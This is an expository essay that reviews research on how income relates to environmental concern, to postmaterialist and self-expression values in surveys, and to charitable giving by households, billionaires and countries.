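Researchers can ask about environmental concern more directly in a contingent valuation study, where they describe a project, such as protecting a wetland, and ask people how much they would pay for it. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 such studies. They estimate that when income is 1% higher, willingness to pay for ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, is about 0.6% higher (an income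 elasticity of about 0.6).

With that elasticity, doubling income multiplies willingness to pay by 2 to the power of 0.6, or about 1.52. A household that would pay $100 a year at an income of $40,000 would pay about $152 at $80,000, but the share of its income would fall by about a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.19 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the elasticity runs from about 0.5 to 0.7, so the share would fall by between 19 and 29 percent. Estimates for particular services are all below 1, ranging from about 0.4 for water purification to 0.9 for nature's spiritual and religious value.

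Many of these services, such as clean water, benefit the people who pay for them. Existence value, which is what people would pay to preserve a species or habitat even if they never saw or used it, is closer to concern for nature itself. Jacobsen and Hanley (2008), in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, gathered 145 estimates from 46 studies in which existence value played a major part. Willingness to pay again rose with income, but less than proportionally. National income per person predicted it about as well as the respondents' own income, which suggests to them that the wealth of a whole society matters.

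Both analyses compare different groups of people, so they can't show that the same people would offer more if they became richer. Respondents also usually didn't have to pay what they promised. And an elasticity below 1 does not prove that richer people would spend a smaller share of their income on nature if they could buy as much of it as they liked. As Jacobsen and Hanley point out, respondents can only say what a fixed project, or a few versions of it, is worth to them.

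In Pasten and Figueroa's model of the curve, η is the income elasticity of willingness to pay for less pollution. If η were also 0.6, growth would reduce pollution only when σ was above about 1.7, meaning that producers could replace pollution fairly easily. Richer people's greater willingness to pay would help, but any fall in pollution would depend heavily on technology.

### Literacy, rights and equality

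People's willingness to pay for less pollution has no effect on a factory's emissions unless they can influence the government or the owner. Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, therefore suggest that the distribution of power explains part of what others had attributed to income. They assume that the amount of pollution a society allows depends on the sum of everyone's gains and losses from it, each weighted by that person's power.

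Suppose a tannery earns its owner $100,000 a year and does $3,000 of harm to each of 50 neighbours, for a total of $150,000. If everyone has equal power, the tannery closes. If the owner has twice as much power as each neighbour, his gain counts as $200,000 and the tannery stays open, even though nobody's values have changed.

Torras and Boyce tested the idea on seven indicators: sulphur dioxide, smoke, heavy particles, two measures of river quality, and access to safe water and sanitation. Since they could not measure power directly, they used adult literacy, a rating of political rights and civil liberties, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. They estimated the effects separately for countries with incomes above and below $5,000 per person.

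Rights had the most consistent association with lower pollution in the poorer countries, where those with better ratings had less of all three air pollutants and cleaner rivers on both measures. Higher literacy was associated with improvements in four of the seven indicators. Results for income inequality were mixed. In poorer countries, greater inequality was associated with more sulphur dioxide and smoke and less access to safe water, but also with fewer heavy particles. The researchers distrusted their inequality data.

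Adding these measures generally weakened the link between income and pollution. The link was no longer statistically significant for smoke and heavy particles, but it remained for sulphur dioxide and access to safe water. The results support the view that power is part of the explanation, but they don't show that it always matters more than income. Sulphur dioxide also began to rise again at incomes of around $14,000 to $15,000 per person, which casts doubt on the simple curve.

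The test used only one figure per country for each of literacy, rights and inequality, so the researchers could not track how pollution changed within a country as its people gained power. The rights ratings came from 1995, but the air and river measurements ended in 1991. Countries with freer and better-educated citizens may have had cleaner air for some other reason, such as more capable officials.

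Later work has not produced a clear answer. Boyce (2008), in *Is Inequality Bad for the Environment?*, argues that wider political and economic inequality tends to increase environmental harm, other things being equal. But Clement and Meunie (2019) surveyed the theory and found that reducing inequality could either help or harm the environment. It could do harm, for example, because poorer households may spend extra money on more polluting goods than richer households do. Stern notes that variables such as political freedom and trade are usually statistically significant when researchers add them to the regression, but that testing them one at a time has led to no robust conclusions.

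Political freedom may even make carbon dioxide pollution worse. Bettarelli and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joshi and Beck in which political freedom strengthened the harmful effect of economic activity, perhaps because industries in freer countries can lobby against regulation. Another possible reason, based on Torras and Boyce's model, is that political rights let a factory's neighbours vote against its smoke, but many of the people harmed by carbon emissions live abroad or have not been born.

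## Surveys of values across generations and countries

Pollution can fall without any change in what people care about, so asking people what matters to them is a more direct way to study their values. Much of this survey research tests Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, that people most value whatever is in short supply.

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart gives the example of a man lost in a desert who thinks only of water. Once he has water he looks for food, and once he has food he may start to save. Someone who has always had all of these can give priority to belonging, self-expression and intellectual life. Inglehart later called the first person's priorities materialist and the second's postmaterialist.

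He combined this with a socialisation hypothesis, under which people's basic values largely settle before adulthood. Someone who grew up poor may therefore go on hoarding long after becoming rich.

If both hypotheses are right, prosperity changes a society slowly, because a boom does little to change the priorities of people who are already middle-aged. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) expects a lag of 15 or 20 years, until children raised in the boom begin to vote, and then further change as they replace older generations. He also distinguishes security from income. In his theory, values depend on whether people grow up taking survival for granted, which is a result of the welfare state as well as wages.

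### The four-item question

In early 1970, interviewers asked about 10,400 people in six West European countries to choose the two most desirable of these goals:

- keeping order in the nation (materialist)
- fighting rising prices (materialist)
- giving people more say in important political decisions (postmaterialist)
- protecting freedom of speech (postmaterialist)

People who choose both materialist goals count as materialists, those who choose both postmaterialist goals count as postmaterialists, and those who choose one of each count as mixed. Researchers then score a country either by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists, or by averaging everyone's score, with 1 for a materialist, 2 for a mixed answer and 3 for a postmaterialist. If 40 percent are materialists, 50 percent mixed and 10 percent postmaterialists, the first method gives −30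 and the second gives 1.7.

The 1970 answers differed greatly by age:

| Country | Materialists aged 16–24 | Materialists aged 65+ | Postmaterialists aged 16–24 | Postmaterialists aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20% | 44% | 29% | 5% |
| Belgium | 19% | 45% | 26% | 2% |
| Italy | 18% | 54% | 28% | 4% |
| France | 21% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| West Germany | 21% | 56% | 23% | 2% |
| Britain | 25% | 50% | 14% | 5% |

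Britain had been the richest of the six countries before the Second World War, but its economy grew about half as fast as the others afterwards. So Inglehart tested his theory by predicting that older Britons would be more postmaterialist than people their age in the other countries, and that young Britons would differ less from their elders than young people elsewhere did. Both predictions held, although older Britons led by only a few percentage points. Inglehart could not explain why young Italians were more postmaterialist than their country's economic history would suggest.

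In each country, people with more education and better jobs were also more likely to be postmaterialists. A working-class Frenchman of 20 had about the same priorities as a middle-class Frenchman in his fifties. Inglehart took this as evidence that youth alone did not make people postmaterialist, since otherwise the two classes would have to age in completely different ways.

### Separating age, period and generation

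A single survey can't show whether young people differ from old people because of their age or because of when they were born. An age effect is a change in people as they get older, such as worrying more about prices once they have children. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between generations. A period effect is a change that affects everyone at about the same time, such as one caused by a recession.

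Repeated surveys let researchers follow people born in the same years, even if each survey interviews different individuals. If ageing makes people more materialist, each generation's line on a chart of values over time should slope towards materialism. If generations differ permanently, the lines should stay flat and apart. If current conditions affect all generations, which is called a period effect, the lines should rise or fall together.

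Inglehart calls this the only conclusive way to settle the matter, but even it can't fully separate the three effects. Suppose a generation's postmaterialism follows this equation:

score = a × age + p × year of survey + c × year of birth

Age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every predicted score unchanged. For example, suppose each later year of birth adds half a point, and neither age nor survey year has an effect. The data would look the same if birth year had no effect, each year of age subtracted half a point, and each later survey year added half a point.

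More surveys of the same kind don't solve the problem, so researchers have to use other evidence to judge which explanation is more plausible. Anyone who thinks ageing makes people materialist has to explain what offset that effect for decades. Inglehart also notes that the young and the old held similar values in poor countries with little economic growth over the previous 50 years, which would be surprising if ageing itself changed people's values.

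### What happened after 1970

Inglehart followed the generations in the same six countries until 2006. None became more materialist over the whole period, and most ended up slightly more postmaterialist. All of them moved towards materialism when inflation was high and moved back later. Meanwhile, the oldest generations died. Materialists had outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists slightly outnumbered them. In the United States, a three-to-one materialist lead became a two-to-one postmaterialist lead.

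The date of the European crossover is less certain. Inglehart's figures up to 1997 come from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey sponsored by the European Community, and his later ones from the World Values Survey, a set of national surveys that began in 1981. *After Postmaterialism* (Inglehart, 2016) reports that postmaterialists were ahead by 2000. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, however, materialists still led by about 12 points.

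The change also slowed. By 2006, the four generations born after the war had nearly identical scores, though the two youngest were slightly less postmaterialist than the two before them. Inglehart argues that the change slowed because economic security had stopped rising for most West Europeans, which he attributes to greater inequality, cuts to the welfare state and youth unemployment.

### From survival to self-expression

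Inglehart came to see postmaterialism as one part of a wider shift from survival values to self-expression values. He and Wayne Baker took the average answers from many countries and used factor analysis to find which ones tended to go together. In countries with strong survival values, people were more likely to say that men make better political leaders and to reject foreigners or gay people as neighbours. They were also less likely to be happy, trust others, sign petitions or recycle.

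A second scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, respect for authority and national pride, to what Inglehart calls secular-rational values. He associates the move towards secular-rational values with industrialisation, and the move to self-expression with the later shift from industry to services.

Some of the changes in Western Europe were large. In France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands combined, the share of people who said men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 20 percent in 2006. The share who said homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. In 1981, 75 percent of people aged 65 or over held that view, compared with 34 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

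The two scales are based on national averages, so they don't show that an individual who gets richer will move along them. The group averages for British household budgets had the same limitation.

### Childhood security or education

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, tested whether childhood conditions explain the differences between generations. They used Eurobarometer surveys from eight countries between 1973 and 1984. They recorded national income and inflation when each respondent was about 11, the age at which conditions best predicted later answers. They then compared the effect of these conditions with the effects of education, age, living in a city and the economy at the time of the survey.

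Education was the strongest predictor of postmaterialism among individuals. An increase of one standard deviation in education was associated with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in postmaterialism, while an increase of one standard deviation in current inflation was associated with a decrease of 0.16. Childhood inflation had no effect, and higher national income in childhood was associated with very slightly less postmaterialism, the opposite of what Inglehart predicted. Adjusting for education and current inflation left almost no difference between generations.

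They argue that the two postmaterialist goals are democratic principles, which people learn to appreciate at school. If so, a country could become more postmaterialist by educating its people, whether or not they felt secure as children. Wealth would still matter indirectly, since rich countries can afford more schooling.

Inglehart replied that education is partly a stand-in for a secure childhood, because prosperous parents keep their children in school longer. He and the political scientist Paul Abramson pointed out that better-educated people were more postmaterialist even among Germans educated under Hitler and Italians educated under Mussolini, whose schools were unlikely to teach democratic principles. They also objected that Duch and Taylor had left out everyone born before 1939, for lack of reliable economic data, and so had excluded the generations that suffered most. Duch and Taylor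 answered that adding the older generations made little difference.

Neither side could measure how secure each respondent had felt as a child. National income when the respondent was 11 is a crude substitute, because rich and poor children of the same age in the same country get the same figure. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting effect of growing up in a prosperous country than against a lasting effect of growing up in a secure family.

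The Soviet Union poses a separate problem for the theory. In a 1990 survey of its European part, 11 percent of people were postmaterialists, not far below Italy's 14 percent, despite a failing economy. Inglehart attributed this to secure jobs, cheap food and free medical care. Duch and Taylor argue that this explanation makes the theory impossible to refute, because one can attribute almost any country's score to some kind of security that income doesn't measure.

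### Prices, jobs and changes among adults

One of the four goals is to fight rising prices, so people choose it more often when prices are rising. The political scientist Scott Flanagan found that the share of materialists in Japan fell from 38 percent in 1976 to 14 percent in 1980, too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones. Inglehart accepts that inflation affects the scores but considers the effect temporary.

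Unemployment may distort the scores in the other direction. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that people worried about jobs find no suitable goal on the list. They may choose more political say instead, and so look less materialist just when they feel less secure. Inglehart and Abramson later replied with figures from Germany. In 1997 unemployment was 19 percent in the east and 8.4 percent in the west, yet surveys from around then classed only 9 percent of people in the east as postmaterialists, compared with 16 percent in the west. This makes it unlikely that unemployment explains most of the rise in postmaterialism, although the two parts of Germany also differed in many other ways.

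Tormos (2012), in *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto*, estimated how much of the rise came from adults changing their answers. He used the Eurobarometer series for Inglehart's six countries to calculate what would have happened if no new generations had entered the population. Abramson and Inglehart had used the same method for 1970 to 1984 and found no lasting rise without new generations, but those were years of high inflation and economic trouble. Tormos extended the series to 1999 and fitted straight lines to the trends with and without new generations. The balance rose by 26.8 points with them and by 16.9 to 20.5 points without them, depending on how he treated the oldest people. By this estimate, 63 to 76 percent of the rise came from changes within generations.

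The estimate depends heavily on fitting straight lines to the data. The actual balance rose by only about 15 points, from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999. Tormos's figures for each generation imply that about 4 of those points, roughly a quarter of the rise, would have occurred even if the mix of generations had stayed as it was in 1970. A line fitted to the whole series is less sensitive to one unusual year than a comparison of 1970 with 1999, but the series fluctuates too much for a straight line to describe it well. Some of the change within generations may also reflect the fall in inflation after the early 1980s.

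Russia is another reason to doubt that adult values are nearly fixed. The 1990 Soviet survey implies a ratio of materialists to postmaterialists of about 3 to 1, and Inglehart later put the ratio in Russia at 28 to 1. The surveys covered different areas, but a change this large within two decades must have involved many adults. The shift fits the scarcity hypothesis, since the Soviet collapse made life much less secure, but it does not fit the idea that values settle in childhood.

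### What parties promise

*The Broken Promise of Postmaterialism?* (Trastulli 2020) used a database that classifies the contents of election manifestos to compare parties in 20 West European countries from 1990 to 2019. On average, just under 40 percent of a manifesto concerned materialist issues and just under 20 percent concerned postmaterialist ones. More than 85 percent of manifestos gave more space to materialist issues, and that space grew over the period. The main exception was green parties. If voters' priorities had changed as much as Inglehart thought, parties might have been expected to give more space to postmaterialist issues.

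The manifestos show that postmaterialist issues have not simply displaced older ones in what parties offer, but they are weaker evidence against a change in voters' values. A party that wants to govern has to explain its plans for taxes, pensions and hospitals even if most of its voters care more about free speech. Inglehart himself expected economic issues to remain important.

### Income, growth and the fear of falling behind

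Postmaterialism is more common in richer countries. In Inglehart's comparison of countries that together hold over 90 percent of the world's population, national income per person in 1995 correlated at 0.65 with later postmaterialism. The ratio of materialists to postmaterialists ranged from 55:1 in Pakistan to 1:5 in Sweden.

The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth matters more than the level of income. In his account, people judge their living standards against both their own past and what other people have. When most people are doing better than they or their parents used to, they worry less about who is ahead of them and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and let minorities advance. When incomes stagnate, they guard their position, even in a rich country. Friedman draws mainly on the histories of the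 United States, Britain, France and Germany, and acknowledges that the Great Depression is an exception, since it led Americans to support the New Deal.

Friedman's account conflicts with Hopkins and Kornienko's model of status, in which almost everyone spends more to keep up with others when the whole society gets richer. The two differ over whether being better off than in the past makes up for not being better off than one's neighbours.

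Inglehart reports that countries with faster recent growth have fewer postmaterialists. China, for example, had grown very quickly but had few of them, which he attributes to the poverty and famine that many living Chinese remember. This doesn't refute Friedman, because poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones, and their low incomes could be hiding a benefit of growth. A fairer test would follow the same countries as their growth speeds up and slows down. Duch and Taylor compared Soviet generations and found more postmaterialism among those who grew up when growth was slower. But they had only five age groups, and growth had been slowing for years, so they couldn't separate the effect of slower growth from that of being younger or better educated.

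The two theories make similar predictions when growth in a rich country stops benefiting most of its people. Inglehart and Norris (2017), in *Trump and Populist-Authoritarian Parties*, argue that this has happened in many developed democracies. Almost all the economic gains went to those at the top, many other people lost income and job security, and immigration increased. They call the result the "silent revolution in reverse", in which insecure people unite behind strong leaders and reject outsiders. They argue that resentment of cultural change explains who supports authoritarian populists, while falling security explains why support is higher than it was 30 years ago.

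If they are right, a society's average income is a poor predictor of its tolerance, because a country can get richer while most of its people feel less secure. But their explanation relies on conditions that affected all generations for three decades, which is hard to reconcile with Inglehart's earlier view that such effects are short-lived and largely cancel out.

### Divergence and the direction of cause

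In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values grew further apart over that period, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The gap grew most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, but geographic proximity predicted similarity increasingly well.

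Much of the world became richer during those years, so growing wealth does not quickly make countries' values alike. Inglehart's theory allows for a long delay, and people who grew up in recent prosperity may still change their countries' values. But the growing importance of geography suggests that wealth may have different effects in different cultures. A rich society might use its new security to support religious education or family obligations instead of individual self-expression.

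Wealth and tolerance could also be correlated because tolerance helps countries get rich. *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018) examines whether values or wealth changed first. Surveys of values don't go back a hundred years, so Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson reconstructed past changes from the answers of people born in different decades. They found that a decline in the importance of religion generally came before economic growth, and that tolerance for individual rights predicted later growth even better. These results held when they adjusted for education and shared cultural history.

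The reconstruction assumes that old people's answers today reflect the values they held when they were young. If adults change as much as Tormos estimates, the reconstructed dates could be wrong. Better government, or something else, could also have encouraged both tolerance and growth. Still, the study makes it risky to treat the whole correlation between wealth and self-expression as an effect of wealth.

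### Broader values or different ones

The four-item question can't be used to tell whether people have come to value more things. Everyone who answers fully chooses two goals, so someone who switches from maintaining order and fighting rising prices to protecting free speech and giving people more say in politics has changed priorities but not added any. Inglehart noted in 1971 that most people valued all four goals and that he was measuring only which ones they put first.

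Asking people to rate each goal separately lets them value more of everything. Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis did this in Australia in the 1980s and found that people who rated materialist goals highly also tended to rate postmaterialist goals highly, and that younger people were no more postmaterialist than older ones. Inglehart objected that respondents can rush through such a list approving of nearly everything. That is a weakness, but forced choice has the opposite one, because it makes goals that people hold together seem to conflict. On this evidence, the two sets of values are compatible, but there is no sign that younger Australians held more of them.

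There is better evidence that people's concern has extended to more groups. In 1970, an average of 61 percent of postmaterialists across the six countries clearly supported European political integration, compared with 30 percent of materialists. Later declines in hostility to gay people and in support for giving men priority for jobs also mean that respondents were willing to recognise the claims of people they had previously given lower priority.

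However, people with secular-rational values give less importance to religion, authority and national pride, and people with self-expression values give less importance to hard work and to raising children in a two-parent home. Some of these older values lead people to give time or money to others. A man who no longer feels bound by duty may stop supporting his elderly father, and a woman who leaves her church may stop visiting its sick members. In Inglehart's country comparison, the belief that government should ensure everyone is provided for is associated with survival values, not self-expression values. Poor people may hold that belief because they need the help, but the association still shows that self-expression values and concern for others are different.

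Tolerance can also take little effort. Accepting a neighbour's divorce or sexuality requires only leaving the neighbour alone, whereas caring for a sick neighbour takes time and money. Also, not all of the concerns that political scientists class as postmaterialist are generous. Trastulli found that nationalist parties divided their manifestos more evenly between materialist and postmaterialist issues than most parties did, partly because the postmaterialist category includes disputes over national identity and tradition.

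The surveys therefore provide better evidence that respondents accept the rights of a wider range of people, and have different priorities, than that they value a larger number of ends. They also mostly record what people say they value, not what they give away. The self-expression scale includes a few questions about conduct, such as whether people have recycled something or signed a petition, but neither takes much money or effort.

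## Records of charitable giving, social spending and foreign aid

Giving costs the donor money, so records of gifts are better evidence of the values people act on than what they tell interviewers. But these records usually omit cash given to a neighbour, and they count a donation to an opera house in full even if it mostly benefits the donor's friends.

### Four decades of American giving

American charities received $617.2 billion in 2025, 3 percent more than in 2024 after inflation, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Of this, $394.2 billion came from living individuals, $117.2 billion from foundations, $62.2 billion from bequests and $43.7 billion from corporations.

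Individual giving by Americans has not shown a lasting rise as a share of disposable (after-tax) income. Uchida (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* that the share peaked at 2.4 percent in 2000 and again in 2005, fell to 1.7 percent in 2023, the lowest since 1995, and has hardly moved since. Americans are much richer than they were in 1995 and give many more dollars, but their giving has grown only about as fast as their income over those 30 years (an income elasticity of about 1), and more slowly than their income since 2005 (an elasticity of less than 1).

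Individuals' share of the total also fell, from 80 percent in 1986–1990 to 70 percent in 2016–2020 and 64 percent in 2025, while foundations' share rose from 7 percent to 18 percent. Since foundations mostly hand out money that rich people gave them earlier, this is partly a shift from many donors to a few rich ones. The charity monitor Give.org notes in *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026) that individual giving has become more concentrated too.

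Some people may have stopped giving because they expect the rich to give instead. In a 2023 survey by Give.org, 59 percent of former donors with household incomes above $70,000 agreed that people with significantly more money should give instead of them. This resembles crowding out, but these former donors may not have checked whether anyone richer was giving.

### Do richer households give a larger share?

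Many single-country studies find a U-shaped curve, in which the poorest and richest households give the largest shares of their income. Others find that the share stays flat or falls steadily as income rises. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their samples and what they divide the gifts by.

One such choice is whether to leave out people who give nothing. Suppose 40 percent of poor households give 4 percent of their income, 90 percent of rich households give 2 percent, and the rest give nothing. A study of donors alone would find the poor twice as generous, but across all households the poor give 1.6 percent on average and the rich 1.8 percent.

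American tax returns create a similar problem because they record gifts only for households that itemise their deductions, or list them one by one. Suppose ten households each have an income of $15,000. Nine give $100 each and don't itemise. The tenth, a retired couple with large savings, gives $5,000 and claims the deduction. The tax data then show one low-income household giving 33 percent of its income, although the ten together gave 3.9 percent of their combined income. The couple also isn't poor, because it has savings to give from.

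Meer and Priday tried to avoid these problems in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (2021) by using a survey that includes non-givers and households that don't itemise. It covers 10,665 American households, interviewed every other year from 2000 to 2016. Priday reports in EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020) that the average share of income given ranged only from 1.44 to 2.01 percent across income groups.

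That result depends on an adjustment for a few extreme cases. Without it, households with incomes up to $11,200 gave over 33 percent of their income on average, compared with 1.84 percent for everyone else. The adjustment is reasonable if most of the extreme givers are like the retired couple, but it would hide real generosity if some of them were poor. According to The NonProfit Times' *Generosity Across Income And Wealth*, the share of income given rises with a household's wealth but hardly varies with income.

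European studies tend to find that people with higher incomes give a smaller share of them. *Investigating the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile Using Register-Based Data* (2018) combined Danish official registers with records of actual donations and found a strong negative relationship between income and the share given. It covered only donors, so it has the first problem described above. But a Dutch survey of 1,316 people in 2003 found that income had no effect on whether people gave and a negative effect on the share they gave. Religion and age could not explain the negative effect.

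Both studies suggest a "giving standard", a shared idea of what is proper to give in a particular situation. If everyone puts €5 in the collecting tin, poorer people give a larger share of their income, but that would reflect a social norm as much as greater concern for others.

The results also depend on the statistical method. A researcher who fits a quadratic equation, like the one in the pollution studies, can find a U or an upside-down U but not a curve with several bends. A review of 26 studies of income and giving concluded that their designs varied too much for the results to be comparable. The reviewers then applied different methods to the same 20,000 Austrian tax records and got different results.

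Comparing households with each other also can't show whether the rich were more inclined to give before they became rich. Meer and Priday therefore studied how the same household's giving changed with its income and wealth. A household whose income rose from $60,000 to $70,000, or about 17 percent, became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give and gave about 26 percent more. When its wealth rose from $150,000 to $200,000, or 33 percent, it gave 9.8 percent more. Lasting differences between households can't explain these increases, but other changes that come with a raise could, such as a new employer that collects for charity.

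The survey included only two observations of households with incomes above $2 million, so Priday used tax tables for this group, which gave about 30 percent of all household donations in 2016. Households with incomes of $2 million to $5 million gave an average of 3.44 percent of their income, and those with incomes of $10 million or more gave about 8.6 percent.

These percentages probably overstate what the gifts cost the donors. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for taxes on great fortunes, calculates in *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) that tax breaks can cover up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives. The richest Americans also hold much of their wealth in unsold shares, and gains on these don't count as taxable income. A founder who reports $10 million of income in a year when their shares gain $1 billion could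 give away 10 percent of that income, or $1 million, which is a thousandth of the gain.

### The 400 richest Americans

*Forbes* magazine avoids this problem by comparing billionaires' lifetime gifts with their wealth. In 2025 it estimated that the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion, or 4.6 percent of what they would have had if they had kept it all, down from 5 percent a year earlier. The estimate, reprinted in Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* (2025), leaves out money still held by their foundations.

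The share fell because the group's fortunes rose by about 22 percent in one year, while its recorded lifetime giving rose by only about 11 percent. CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026) reports that the fortunes then grew by another $1.4 trillion, to $8 trillion in September 2026. To keep the share at 4.6 percent, the 400 would have had to add nearly $70 billion to their lifetime giving in that year, more than twice what they added the year before.

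Giving varied widely around the average. Forty percent of the 400 had given away less than 1 percent of their wealth, and 74 percent had given less than 5 percent. Eleven had given at least 20 percent. The investor George Soros had given more than 75 percent. Lynn Schusterman, the widow of an oil billionaire, had given more than 45 percent, and MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, had given 36 percent.

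Among the twelve richest Americans in a list published by ProPakistani (2026), only the investor Warren Buffett had given at least 10 percent. He had given $68.3 billion, or 32 percent. Elon Musk had given about $500 million, or 0.06 percent, and Google's co-founder Larry Page about $100 million, or 0.03 percent. Only 19 of the 50 largest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest people, according to Fortune (2026).

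Giving varies widely among the richest people, and many give almost nothing, which suggests that extra wealth does not reliably broaden people's aims. This variation fits better with the idea that wealth lets people act more fully on values they already have. George Soros, for example, traces his giving to surviving the Nazi occupation of Budapest as a boy, long before he was rich.

The figures may omit some gifts, because Forbes found no information about the giving of 31 of the 400 and some donors give quietly. But unrecorded gifts would have to total several times the recorded ones to bring the average to even 20 percent.

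### Pledges, growing fortunes and late bequests

In 2010, Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. In *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies counted how many had kept the promise. Of the 57 original American signers (individuals, couples or families), only Laura and John Arnold had done so while alive and still rich. Among 22 signers who had died, eight had given away half or more, and only one, the duty-free shopping magnate Chuck Feeney, had given everything before death.

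A promise to give by the time of one's death isn't broken while the signer is alive, so the record of signers who have died is more informative. Even that record can be incomplete, because an estate may take years to pay a bequest. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid out a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025, seven years after he died.

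Fast-growing fortunes also make large donors look less generous. If a donor starts with $10 billion, earns 10 percent a year on her investments and gives away 5 percent of her fortune each year, she will have given about $10.8 billion after 15 years, more than she started with. But she will still have about $20.8 billion, so her gifts will be only 34 percent of the two combined. The 32 original American signers who were still billionaires in 2025 had become 283 percent richer since they signed.

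Giving billions well also takes time. A donor may need staff to find good projects, and a charity that suddenly receives ten times its usual budget may waste it. But Scott has given away $26 billion in a few years, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026). The difficulty of giving well also doesn't explain why so many of the 400 have given less than 1 percent, since they could give several times as much and still give less than many of their peers. Fortune (2025) reports that about a quarter of the pledge's signers had known donations of less than $1 million in ten years.

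Money given to a foundation can also take longer to benefit anyone. The original signers had given $164 billion, about 80 percent of their total giving, to private foundations. A spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called the Institute's report misleading because it excluded such gifts. But the count of fulfilled pledges seems to include them, since the Arnolds were counted and their gifts went mostly to their own foundation.

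How soon the money reaches a working charity depends on how fast the foundation spends it. Collins and colleagues found that the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1 percent in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5 percent. Foundations' investments returned about 7.2 percent a year over the five years to the end of 2025. A foundation that kept earning and paying out at those rates would keep growing. The foundations of living original signers spent faster, at a median of 9.2 percent in 2023.

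In July 2026, Warren Buffett sped up the transfer of $140 billion to his family's foundations (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett is handing $140 billion to his family's foundations*). If the foundations paid out only 5 percent a year, they would give away $7 billion in the first year and keep the rest for purposes that his children or later trustees may choose. Most of the $140 billion wouldn't yet count towards breadth of values, because it wouldn't have gone to any cause.

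The share of American billionaires who have signed the Giving Pledge has not risen as fortunes have grown. It was about 14 percent in the pledge's first year and is almost 13 percent today, while the number of American billionaires has more than doubled.

### Which causes donors support

Giving a larger share doesn't necessarily mean acting on more values, so the causes donors choose are better evidence of breadth than the amounts they give. Rich and poor Americans choose surprisingly similar causes. In Meer and Priday's survey, low-income households gave 43 to 55 percent of their donations to religious purposes, and the highest-income households gave 32 to 39 percent. The highest-income households gave almost three times as much to religion as to the arts and education combined.

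The difference in religious giving suggests that richer donors give slightly more broadly, because a smaller share of their giving goes to religion, the largest category. But a congregation may fund a school, a food bank and a mission abroad, so donations recorded as religious can serve several purposes. A lower religious share also does not mean fewer dollars for religion, since richer households give much more in total.

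American giving as a whole moved in the same direction in 2025. After inflation, gifts to religion were flat, while gifts to education rose 8.9 percent and those to environmental and animal charities rose 8.2 percent. According to Giving USA, environmental and animal charities still received only 4 percent of the total, and international affairs 5 percent. Foundations received 12 percent, but the figures don't show which causes that money will eventually support.

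The largest donors often fund several fields. In 2025, Michael Bloomberg gave $4.3 billion, mainly for climate change, public health and city government, and Gates gave $3.7 billion to his foundation for health, education, gender equality and global development, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy 50 2026* (2026). Allen's bequest went to a fund for science and technology. These donors support causes that a household of modest means couldn't fund on any useful scale. The Gates Foundation's health work also benefits many people in poor countries who can do nothing for Gates in return.

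They are also the donors who gave most, so their giving doesn't show what the typical billionaire supports. A list of fields doesn't show how evenly the money is spread across them either. As with the British household budgets, rich people as a group could give broadly even if each of them concentrated on a few causes.

### Richer and poorer countries

People in richer countries say they give a smaller share of their income. For its World Giving Report (2025), the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, asked people how much they earned after tax in 2024 and how much they gave to charities, to religious organisations and directly to people in need outside their family and friends.

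| Country group | Average share of income given | Highest in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.45% | Uganda, 2.04% |
| Lower-middle income | 1.43% | Nigeria, 2.83% |
| Upper-middle income | 1.02% | China, 2.19% |
| High income | 0.70% | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, 1.92% |

People in rich countries still give far more money. If the average person earns $40,000 in one country and $1,000 in another, giving 0.7% of income in the first comes to $280, while giving 1.45% in the second comes to $14.50.

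The Charities Aid Foundation's *People in wealthy countries donate significantly less than low-income countries* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 50,000 people in 101 countries. Its figures are what respondents remembered or chose to report, and nobody checked them against bank records. People may exaggerate more where giving is a religious duty. In poor countries, surveys may also reach better-off residents more easily than the poorest.

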